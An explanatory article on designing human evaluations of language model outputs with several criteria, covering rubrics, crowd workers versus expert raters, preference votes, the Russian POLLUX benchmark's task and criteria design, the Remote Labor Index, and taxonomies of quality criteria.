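# Designing human evaluation of language model outputs with several criteria, crowd workers and experts

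## What a multi-criteria human evaluation is

In a multi-criteria human evaluation, people read text that a language model wrote and score it separately on several named aspects of quality. An essay, for example, might get one score for grammar, another for factual accuracy and a third for how well it suits its readers. Researchers use the method to find a model's weaknesses, to choose between models for a particular job, and to check whether automatic graders give the same scores as people would.

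### Why there is no answer key

A computer can mark an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice test by comparing the answer with a stored one, but this doesn't work for a summary, a contract or a poem, because there are too many good answers to list in advance. For years researchers relied on automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on natural language generation, argues that these measures penalize current models for good answers that are worded differently from the reference. In 2025, 61.8% of the machine translation papers in the survey still reported BLEU.

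Some parts of an open-ended response have a right answer, which a tester can check by, for example, running a program or looking up a date. Deciding whether the program is easy to maintain, or whether an essay stresses what matters, takes judgement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) notes that researchers depend on human raters most where exact correctness alone cannot measure quality.

### The terms, in one example

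Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model drafts court rulings. The prompt is the request the researcher gives the model, with any accompanying text. Here, it is an instruction to write the ruling, plus two pages of facts about a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit. The response is what the model writes back.

The researcher decides to score the response on two criteria, or named aspects of quality. The first is readability, which is whether a person with no legal training can follow who won and why. The second is legal form, which is whether the ruling contains the parts that the law requires, including the operative part, in which the court states what it orders. For each criterion, the researcher writes a rubric, the rules for scoring a response. The rubric for legal form might give 0 if a required part is missing, 1 if all the parts are there but some of the wording is faulty,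 and 2 if a court could issue the ruling as it stands.

Crowd workers, who are hired without specialist qualifications and stand in for ordinary users, rate readability. Domain experts, in this case lawyers, have training and professional experience in the field and rate legal form. A rating is one rater's score for one response on one criterion, and the overlap is the number of raters who score the same response on the same criterion. If three crowd workers give the ruling 2, 2 and 1 for readability, and two lawyers give it 0 and 1 for legal form, the researcher has five ratings, with an overlap of three on readability and two on legal form. The averages are 1.67 and 0.5, so the ruling is easy to read but not in a form a court could use.

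The two lawyers' disagreement is worth checking. One of them may have overlooked something, but it is just as likely that the rubric has no rule on whether a missing date counts as a missing part.

### What a single vote leaves out

The main alternative to scoring by criterion is the preference vote, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, collects such votes from the public. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models as data-science assistants from 2,038 votes. Researchers often turn votes into a ranking by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor A a single number, its strength s(A), and sets the probability that A beats B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best account for who beat whom.

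Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that voters don't need to learn definitions of criteria, and that a direct comparison can reveal small differences that a fixed scale misses. Votes are also quicker. In their study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports by overall quality, and 90 minutes when they also judged each report on each criterion.

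Suppose two voters compare two versions of the court ruling. A lay reader prefers the version in plain prose and does not notice that it contains no order. A lawyer prefers the other version. The tally is one win each, which does not show that the lay reader voted on readability and the lawyer on legal form, or that the lay reader was not qualified to judge legal form.

Overall preference votes don't record which quality decided each choice, which can hide differences between models. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning questions from two existing collections of votes and re-ranked the same models on each of twelve qualities. Three early chat models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1, still ranked highest. But Claude v1 did badly at avoiding repetition, and in one of the collections GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic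 accuracy and self-consistency. Language models acting as judges scored each quality in place of human raters, so the individual rankings deserve some caution.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers give each response an overall score from 1 to 5, on whatever grounds they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each response contained. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the prompt lowered it much less. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model's statements are true.

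Overall verdicts from experts have the same defect. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge each pair of reports, and the two agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie against a win as disagreement. They disagreed partly because they valued different things. When the researchers compared each expert's rankings with that expert's own scores on separate criteria, one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage, while another's gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, gives the same explanation: when experts are asked for one overall rating, one emphasizes technique and another mood, and this difference in weighting looks like a disagreement about quality. Its raters therefore scored brush technique, coloration, composition and conception separately.

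Researchers also cannot recover the separate criteria from the votes afterwards. Hwang and colleagues used a model to score reports for coverage, the share of the necessary points a report contains. Over 60 pairs of reports, the model's coverage scores agreed with the experts' overall preferences in 25.0% of cases and with the same experts' ratings of coverage in 58.3%. Sixty pairs is a small sample, but a second set of 75 pairs, on questions the experts had written themselves, showed nearly the same jump, from 25.3% to 60.0%.

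Separate criteria do not solve the lay reader's problem, however, and can disguise it. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either confidently or cautiously, in instructions that the raters could not see. They checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves as a standard of comparison. Crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in the confident responses, even though factual accuracy was a criterion they had to mark. To test attention, the researchers included responses that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory. A mismatch with the prompt cannot cause those errors, so a bad impression on one criterion had spread to the others.

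In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers and experts rated summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The workers' scores did not track the experts' on any of the four criteria. The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. On consistency, agreement between the workers and the experts was −0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model judge reached 0.65 on the same criterion. The model judges also disagreed with the experts on fluency, so the workers may not be solely responsible for the disagreement there.

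A designer therefore has to match raters to criteria, which is a large part of the work. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference votes work well for ranking whole systems, but that judging a single quality requires ratings of that quality from people with suitable expertise. Whether raters compare or score responses is a separate choice from whether they judge them overall or by criterion. Raters can compare responses on one criterion at a time, and in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* paired comparison helped most with the most subjective qualities. Large evaluations with dozens of criteria usually use scores instead, because a rater can score one response without seeing another.

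### POLLUX, the running example

POLLUX is an evaluation of this kind for text in Russian. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues built it at Sber, a large Russian bank that also develops language models, together with HSE University (*Eye of Judgement*, 2025). They wanted a method that, unlike side-by-side votes, would show why a response scored well or badly. They also used the human ratings to test model judges they had trained to imitate the raters. The evaluation covers 35 task types, from brainstorming and translation to program code and official documents. Experts wrote all 2,100 prompts from scratch, and seven models answered them: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, and the Russian models GigaChat, YandexGPT and T-Pro. GigaChat is Sber's own product, which matters when interpreting its scores.

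The result was 11,500 responses. Ten panels of experts and one panel of crowd workers rated them, and every rating came with a short written reason. After cleaning, the researchers kept 467,751 ratings. They had 66 criteria in all, of which about fifteen applied to any one response, and they sorted them into five tiers:

- Critical criteria ask whether a response is so broken, or so plainly a refusal, that nobody can score it.
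- General criteria apply to any text, such as the absence of language errors.
- Domain-specific criteria belong to a style of writing, such as correct terminology in a scientific or legal text.
- Task-specific criteria belong to one kind of request, such as the quality of the rhymes in a poem.
- Subjective criteria record a reader's impression, such as how useful the response seems.

The court ruling from the example above would go to the panel for law, diplomacy and business. All seven models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since surpassed them, so their scores are out of date. POLLUX is worth studying for its design, because few evaluations have combined so many criteria with so many human raters. It also documents most of its choices, including several forced by a shortage of experts.

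### How often researchers use human raters, and what they ask them

Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers published at four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and had three language models extract how each paper evaluated generated text. After further checks and filtering, 3,334 papers on the thirty most common tasks remained. The final results agreed with human readers on whether a paper used human raters for 90% of a test sample, nearly as often as two human readers agreed with each other (about 92%).

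Human raters appear in 1,711 of the 3,334 papers, or just over half. The share fell from 51% to 43% in 2025, when model judges, at 46%, became more common for the first time. Papers on machine translation or question answering were about half as likely as other papers to use human raters, while papers on summarization or dialogue were somewhat more likely.

The following criteria appeared most often in the papers' human evaluations. The counts rank the criteria but are not shares of the 3,334 papers.

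| Criterion | Papers | Names that researchers used for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 806 | fluency, language fluency |
| Relevance to the prompt | 805 | relevance, adequacy |
| Factual truth | 778 | factuality, factual consistency |
| Correctness | 694 | correctness, accuracy |
| Coherence | 630 | coherence, semantic coherence |
| Overall quality or preference | 499 | overall quality, preference |
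| Consistency with the prompt | 476 | faithfulness, meaning preservation |
| Absence of omissions | 408 | completeness, comprehensiveness |
| Informativeness | 391 | informativeness |
| Internal consistency | 333 | consistency, logical consistency |

The names of criteria can be ambiguous. "Consistency" can mean that a text agrees with the facts, with the material in the prompt or with itself, so a rater who gets only the word has to guess. Yang and colleagues started from 7,418 differently worded criteria and sorted them into a standard list of 117. The ranking is also a poor guide to choosing criteria, because it reflects six years of habit. Dialogue researchers now use fluency as a criterion much less often, probably because nearly all current models write fluently and the score no longer distinguishes them. Summarization researchers have moved towards judging whether summaries are factually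 accurate and free of omissions.

### The order of decisions

A designer first has to decide what the evaluation is for. Preference votes cost less and are enough to find out which of several systems people like best. The designer needs criteria to find out what a system does badly or whether it is fit for a particular use.

The designer first chooses the tasks and prompts, because what a good response contains depends on the kind of text. The designer then derives the criteria from them, sorts the criteria into tiers according to when they apply, and writes a scale and a rubric for each. Dividing the work between crowd workers and experts comes next, because it depends on what a rater must know to apply each rubric. Then the designer recruits and trains the raters, checks their work, and decides how many raters must score each response for the averages to be trustworthy. Finally, the designer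 chooses a rule for combining the ratings into results. It is wise to do this before any ratings arrive, because a designer who has seen the scores can pick the rule that gives the ranking they want.

Limits on money and people can override this order. Martynov and colleagues could engage the experts for question answering and technical problems only briefly, so they ran those 800 prompts on only three of the seven models. They used an overlap of two on the domain-specific and task-specific criteria because their panels had too few experts for more.

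## Choosing the tasks and writing the prompts

An evaluation can only reveal weaknesses that its prompts bring out. Even good raters won't discover that a model leaves the court's order out of a ruling if no prompt asks for a ruling. So the designer needs a list of the things people ask models to do, and enough prompts of each kind. For POLLUX, Martynov and colleagues took the list from logs of real conversations and had the experts refine it before they wrote the prompts.

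### From logs to task types

The logs came from WildChat-1M, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 87,000 of its 837,000 conversations are in Russian, and these contain about 270,000 different prompts. The researchers deleted near-duplicates within a conversation, prompts labeled toxic in the collection, prompts whose first and last 200 characters matched another prompt's, and prompts longer than 200 words. That left 181,000 prompts.

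The researchers used clustering software to group 181,000 prompts by task, because there were too many to sort by hand. The usual method uses a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups prompts whose embeddings are close together. This method alone failed because the longer a prompt was, the more its embedding reflected the subject and the less it reflected the request. For example, if one user pastes a 150-word article about diabetes and adds "summarize", and another pastes the same article and adds "translate", the embeddings are nearly identical and the two prompts land in the same group.

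Their solution was to have a small model, Llama 3 8B, read each prompt and write a short label for the action the user wanted, such as "debug code" or "paraphrase text". The instructions told the model to pick out the imperative verbs and generalize them, with more than a dozen worked examples. The researchers computed a second embedding from the label and joined it to the end of the first. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the two parts have equal length, the similarity of the joined embeddings is a plain average:

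similarity = ½ × (similarity of the prompts + similarity of the labels)

With invented figures, the two diabetes prompts might have a similarity of 0.95 and their labels 0.30, for an average of 0.63. Two requests to summarize different articles might have a similarity of 0.50 and their labels 1.00, for an average of 0.75. The summarization requests are now the closer pair. Because a two-word label counts as much as the whole prompt, a wrong label from the small model can put a prompt in the wrong group.

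The software produced 4,500 clusters. Three researchers looked at the centre of each cluster and gave the cluster a task name of fewer than four words, settling differences by majority vote. They discarded names that occurred only once, then merged the remaining 81 into the 35 task types by grouping tasks that required the same skills.

Discarding the single names removed 43.5% of the clusters, or about 1,960 of them. Some were no doubt noise, but the rule counts clusters and ignores how many prompts each one holds. A request that thousands of users make in nearly the same words can therefore be dropped because its prompts form one large cluster, while a request that users apply to many different subjects forms dozens of clusters and is kept. A name can also be unique only because the researchers worded it differently from a similar one. Martynov and colleagues describe their task types as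 the most common uses and accept that the list may be incomplete. That is reasonable for a general comparison of models, but riskier for a developer looking for failures, since a model may well do worst on requests that few people make. A simple safeguard is to count the prompts in the discarded clusters and keep a random sample of them as an extra type.

The limit of 200 words is harder to defend. The researchers themselves warn that leaving out long prompts would exclude whole kinds of work, such as debugging code. For seven of the 35 task types, including summarizing, style transfer and text analysis, the prompts their own experts later wrote average between 284 and 586 words. These types got onto the list through shorter examples, but a task that nearly always comes with a long document, such as checking a contract, was much less likely to.

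### Genres and difficulty levels

A task type such as "write a literary text" is too broad for an expert to judge, because a good fable and a good sonnet have little in common, so the ten expert panels divided the types further. Five panels covered styles of writing (literature, science, journalism, everyday conversation, and law, diplomacy and business). The others covered editing, translation, program code, science and mathematics problems, and questions of fact. Each panel listed all the genres in its field and chose the most illustrative ones. The finished scheme has 152 tasks at its most detailed level.

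At this point the experts relied on their own view of the field instead of the record of what users wanted. The scheme has 35 literary genres, 26 journalistic and 25 scientific ones, but only seven kinds of official document. Those numbers probably reflect how scholars classify texts more than how often people need a poem or an official letter.

The panels also defined an easy, a medium and a hard version of each task. "Hard" has to mean something different for a translation, where it might involve wordplay, and for a press release, where it might involve several requirements that pull against each other. A single definition would have been useless, so the panels wrote 451. (Three levels for each of 152 tasks would make 456, but the problems in the five science and mathematics subjects have only two levels, school and university.)

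### Writing the prompts from scratch

If the article in a summarizing prompt comes from the web, the model may have trained on it, and perhaps on a summary of it too. A good score would then partly measure memory. Martynov and colleagues barred the experts from using texts from the internet or consulting printed or digital sources. The experts had to invent even the longest texts, some more than 7,000 characters long, and a single prompt took about two hours or more. Supervisors checked that the results were original.

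For most task types, the experts wrote 50 prompts (10 easy, 15 medium and 25 hard). The science and mathematics type and three of the programming types have 125 each, with 25 per subject or programming language. These figures add up to 2,050, which is 50 fewer than the stated total of 2,100. Thirty prompts are meant to elicit a harmful response. Because the researchers wanted to test Russian as people write it, 104 prompts contain metaphors or other figures of speech.

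Two researchers then compared every prompt with the definition of its task and difficulty level, and sent 16% back for revision, even though specialists had written the prompts from detailed definitions. A designer who skips this review can expect many prompts to test something other than their labeled task or difficulty level.

Having a model write the prompts would be much cheaper. Martynov and colleagues did this for a separate set of 26,000 prompts, which they used to train their model judges, and compared the results with the experts' prompts. The experts' prompts averaged from 11 to 586 words depending on the task type, while the averages for the model-written prompts all fell between 70 and 189. For a literary text, the experts typically wrote one line of 11 words and the models wrote 117. For summarizing, the experts' prompts averaged 446 words and the models' 118, so the models were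 supplying much shorter texts to summarize. The researchers thought that the models' prompts read like examination questions and that the experts' were closer to real requests. A long, precise prompt tests whether a model follows instructions, but not how it handles vague requests, which are common.

The experts' prompts are not entirely natural either. Editors removed the typos, which real users leave in, and each prompt stands alone, whereas users often follow up. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a study of conversation logs, sorts follow-up messages into four kinds: extending the task, asking for a correction, asking for a variant, and starting something new. POLLUX doesn't test any of them.

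Writing prompts from scratch protects an evaluation only until somebody publishes them. The POLLUX prompts have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. A designer who plans to reuse an evaluation should keep most of the prompts private.

### Equal numbers and real demand

POLLUX has 50 prompts for most task types, so it gives translation as much weight as recommendations or fact checking. People don't use models for these tasks equally often. *Dataset Signatures* used a model to classify conversations from three public logs: WildChat, LMSYS (from the operators of Chatbot Arena) and ShareGPT (conversations that users chose to share). A conversation can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

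| What the user wanted | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Analysis of information | 35.0% | 33.2% | 53.2% |
| Finding information | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Editing and formatting | 24.6% | 17.2% | 38.2% |
| Translation | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

Giving each task type the same number of prompts still has a statistical advantage, because it makes the average scores on rare types more precise. Suppose that a model's scores on the prompts of one task type have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 2. With 50 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√50, or 0.07. If the researchers had divided 2,100 prompts according to demand, a task type that makes up 0.3% of requests would get about six, and the standard error would rise to 0.20.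 The averages of all seven models on summarizing lie between 1.54 and 1.67, so an error of that size would hide any difference between them. Equal numbers suit comparisons of models on each task type, but estimating how satisfied the average user will be requires weighting each type by its share of real requests, and the choice of weights can change which model comes first.

The same arithmetic limits how far anyone can break down the POLLUX results. Its 2,100 prompts come to about 14 for each of the 152 tasks and fewer than five for each of the 451 difficulty definitions. These fine divisions ensure variety within a task type, but each contains too few prompts for a separate score.

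Using equal numbers of prompts for each task type also makes the choice of log matter less. Role-play is three times as common in LMSYS as in WildChat, so a designer who copied the proportions of either log would get a mix of tasks that reflects that log's users. Martynov and colleagues used WildChat only to find out which task types exist, though the log still had some influence because they discarded task names that occurred only once.

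Ready-made lists of uses are a poor substitute for this kind of sorting. OpenAI has published a list of 24 topics for ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applies it to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and notes that one topic, "Seeking Information", covers the interpretation of medical symptoms, celebrity trivia and questions of law. An evaluation would need a doctor for the symptoms, a lawyer for the legal questions and little expertise for the trivia. The study therefore also clustered the conversations without a list, as POLLUX did, and this revealed uses specific to one country.

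A reader can't always tell from a single prompt why the user is asking. A question about photosynthesis could come from a pupil with homework, who may need an explanation, or from a gardener who only needs an answer, so the user's purpose matters for the criteria. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study at Microsoft, a model read all of a user's conversations and wrote a short profile before classifying each conversation. POLLUX's researchers had no such profile when they named their clusters.

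Logs also go out of date. People mostly ask a model for things they believe it can do, and when WildChat appeared in 2024, users had little reason to give a model a project that would take a professional several days. Accordingly, in all 35 POLLUX task types, one prompt produces one piece of text.

### When the response is a finished project

Models now also work as agents that use software, create files and run for hours without help. To test this, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from paid work instead of chat logs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, built the index.

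For Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. They kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality, and reserved 230 as a private test set. Each project has a written brief, the client's files, and the work that the freelancer delivered, along with its price and the hours it took. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. One client wants an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different cut of stone. Another supplies a recorded voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

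Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. They score it 1 if it fails, 2 if it meets the standard and 3 if it exceeds it, and the majority decides. The main score is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed in the early tests, and evaluators who rejected all the work without looking at it would have agreed every time.

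The score has risen quickly. The July 2026 figures below are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent | Projects at or above the professional's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
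| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models probably explain most of this, but the test conditions changed too. At launch an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized the work before submission. When the response is a finished project, the budget and the software are effectively part of the prompt, so a designer has to fix and report them.

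The July results also cast doubt on difficulty levels that people set in advance. The Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. POLLUX's levels rest on the same kind of human judgement, and half of its prompts for most types are "hard". Anyone who uses such levels can check, once the ratings are in, whether scores fall from easy to hard. If they don't, the levels describe difficulty for people only.

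Evaluators of this work need the right software as well as expertise. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried a model judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier agents. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, though it ranked the agents in nearly the right order.

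Using real projects still leaves gaps in coverage. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields and leaves out physical work, work that takes a long time to assess, and work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the index's tasks are also unusually well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a model can do a whole job. A sample of projects from 2025 will become dated, as a sample of chats does, because freelance work is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and longer hours.

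Some designers choose tasks by how valuable a strong model would be for them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say it is a mistake to pick fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, biology and law, and the researchers deliberately left out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most expensive models, but it doesn't help a land registry decide whether to buy one.

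An organization can draw tasks from its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used jobs its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's rubrics. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A response can easily earn most of the points on a rubric and still be unusable, as when a report has sound analysis but one invented figure.

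## Deriving the criteria

Once the prompts are ready, the designer has to decide which qualities the raters will score. The designer can borrow criteria from earlier research, ask experts or the people who will use the model, have a language model suggest some, or write a new list for every prompt. These methods produce noticeably different lists, so the choice of method partly determines what the evaluation can find.

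### One name for several qualities

Borrowing criteria from earlier papers is harder than their familiar names suggest. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 that reported a human evaluation of generated text. The papers evaluated a quality 478 times, under 204 names. The researchers grouped these cases by what the raters had judged and found 71 distinct criteria. They often had to guess what that was, because the papers gave no definition in 279 cases and left out the question put to the raters in 311.

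Papers can use the same name, such as "fluency", for different criteria. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers that report fluency. One reports that raters judged the fluency of questions, without defining it. Another defines a fluent text as a grammatical one, so it is really measuring grammaticality. A third requires the text to be both grammatical and logical, so its single score mixes two qualities. "The tenant was never in the flat, so the tenant broke the window" would get full marks in the second paper but lose some in the third. According to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" in chatbot research are really grammaticality or naturalness.

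A designer needs to know what the raters were told to look for before reusing a published criterion or comparing two systems' fluency scores from different papers.

QCET is a standard list meant to fix this. Belz and her co-authors began with the 71 criteria from the earlier survey and added others that had been used in a real evaluation, for a total of 92. They then checked the list against 120 randomly chosen papers from 2022 to 2024 and added 19 more, bringing it to 111. Nearly all of the 19 came from automatic measures, which suggests that the list already covered most of what people are asked to judge.

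Belz and colleagues identify a criterion by setting aside the details of the experiment and working out what counts as a better system in it. In one of their examples, eight people book flights by talking to a computer. In another, 200 people look things up with a search engine. Users are timed in both studies, so a better system lets people finish sooner. This criterion is called Task Completion Speed in QCET. Every definition in the list completes a sentence that starts "A better system".

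Designers can apply the same exercise to their own criteria. If two criteria complete the sentence in the same way, one is superfluous. If a criterion needs two completions joined by "and", as the fluency criterion in the third paper does, it should be split.

Sorting criteria like this is difficult. Howcroft's team tested whether its members would assign the same standard names to the criteria in ten papers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.12 among nine people working alone and 0.25 among the five who agreed most. They disagreed partly because the papers explained so little, but a different team would probably still not have arrived at exactly 71 criteria. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the names in their survey into QCET's categories, so their ranking of popular criteria depends on equally difficult judgements.

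### A grid for finding what is missing

The standard names are less useful to a designer than the scheme behind them. Martynov and colleagues adapted it for POLLUX by crossing three frames of reference (the text alone, the prompt, and outside facts) with form and content. That makes a grid of six cells. For the court ruling about the tenant's deposit, a designer might fill it in like this:

| What the rater compares the ruling with | Form | Content |
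|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the text itself | Are the sentences grammatical? | Does the reasoning contradict itself? |
| The prompt | Is it a ruling, as requested, and not a letter? | Does it use the facts of this case correctly? |
| Outside sources | Does it have the parts that the law requires? | Does it state the law correctly? |

An empty cell in the table is a reason to check for a missing criterion. People who list criteria without the table tend to name qualities of the writing and forget to check the ruling against the statutes. The rows also show what raters need. Anyone who reads well can judge the top row, the middle row requires reading two pages of facts, and the bottom row requires a lawyer.

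QCET adds a fourth frame, comparison with a target text, such as the judge's actual ruling in a legal case. This suits tasks with a narrow range of good answers. For open-ended prompts, it can penalize good answers that differ from the target, as BLEU and ROUGE do.

QCET also separates correctness, goodness and features. Correctness means having fewer errors of some kind, such as misspellings. Goodness means having more of a quality that is always welcome, such as clarity. A feature is a quality that is welcome in some texts and unwelcome in others, as formality is in a ruling and a birthday message. The rubric for a feature has to state whether more or less of it is better for the task. POLLUX has separate task types for objective analysis and subjective interpretation of a text, and its task-specific criteria include both "objectivity" and "subjectivity".

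*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording these decisions. For each criterion, researchers enter the type of quality, the aspect of the text it concerns and its frame of reference. Filling it in before the evaluation starts takes little effort and exposes vague criteria.

### How the POLLUX panels filled the grid

Each of the ten expert panels in POLLUX filled in its own copy of the grid for the texts in its field. The panels drew on different sources. The lawyers used academic descriptions of official style, which changes so slowly that they could write criteria for all their genres at once. The translators started from a theory that judges a translation by whether it preserves the features that give the original its effect on the reader. The journalists brainstormed and relied on their own idea of good journalism.

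The panel supervisors and five of the researchers then picked out the 22 criteria that apply to any text, whatever its style. To remove duplicates, the five researchers voted, for each of the 231 possible pairs, on whether scores on the two criteria would rise and fall together. They merged the 32 pairs (13.8%) for which at least three of the five voted yes, which left 13 criteria.

The 32 mergers removed only nine criteria because the pairs overlapped. For example, four criteria that all resemble one another make six pairs but merge into one, which removes three.

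Merging by pairs can combine criteria that voters consider unrelated. For example, voters may link grammar with fluency, and fluency with coherence, but see no link between grammar and coherence. Merging both pairs puts all three into one criterion, the muddled "fluency" that scores grammar and logic together. A designer who uses this method should therefore check that a single sentence still defines each merged group.

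Martynov and colleagues exempted the subjective criteria from merging, because these are supposed to capture a general impression. So they never applied their test of independence to five of the final 13 criteria, including "usefulness" and "general impression", which look like the closest pair. The other eight are two critical and six general criteria. (Their text gives eight general criteria, which would make 15 in total, but their published list has six.)

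The panels then wrote criteria for their own styles and task types, which brought the total to 66. They again had to shorten their lists. The panel for role-play and everyday requests went from 78 criteria to 16, eight for role-play and eight for its other tasks, and the journalists cut their first list to six.

Scoring 78 criteria for every response would have been too expensive, since each criterion took a rater 3.1 minutes on average. The panel instead moved the details into the descriptions of the remaining criteria. For example, according to the description of "depth of elaboration", an objective analysis of a text should find hidden meanings, take account of the historical or social context, examine how the text is built, and compare it with other sources. Four qualities that could have been separate criteria now share one score from 0 to 2. A response that handles context well and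 ignores structure might get a 1, and so might one that does the reverse. The raters' written reasons preserve this difference, but they can't be averaged as scores can.

### What experts, users and models each ask for

In POLLUX, experts and researchers wrote even the criteria meant to reflect an ordinary user's impression. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the ten lay users had all once had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person received three prompts from their field, such as a request for a breakfast cereal or for a hint on an algebra problem, and wrote criteria for a good response. Then they read three responses by different models and added or changed criteria. Five language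 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the same two steps.

For the cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fiber and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts listed. A model-generated criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars. Only the dietitian's criterion could expose a bad recommendation. The lay user's would make the response easier to check, and the model's mostly repeats the topic.

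The researchers sorted all the criteria by subject. The table shows the average number of nutrition criteria each participant wrote before and after seeing responses.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | none, then 0.4 | none |
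| Understandable wording | none, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | none, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet, so an evaluation based only on users' criteria could give a dangerous meal plan full marks. None of the models' criteria covered follow-up questions, which the dietitians considered important because the right advice depends on a person's history and habits. The dietitians thought of a criterion for clear wording only after reading some unclear responses.

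Some criteria contradicted each other. A model's criterion required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian's required it to leave the term out. When a pupil asked for a hint, a teacher's criterion required the response to stop after one step, while a model's required a breakdown of the steps that followed. In both cases the model's criterion rewarded completeness, while the expert was thinking of the person who would read the answer.

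Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any responses and, if the budget allows, return afterwards to look for errors and gaps. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability testing, when they are reading responses anyway. Models should check that the criteria cover everything in the prompt and help people turn vague preferences into precise statements.

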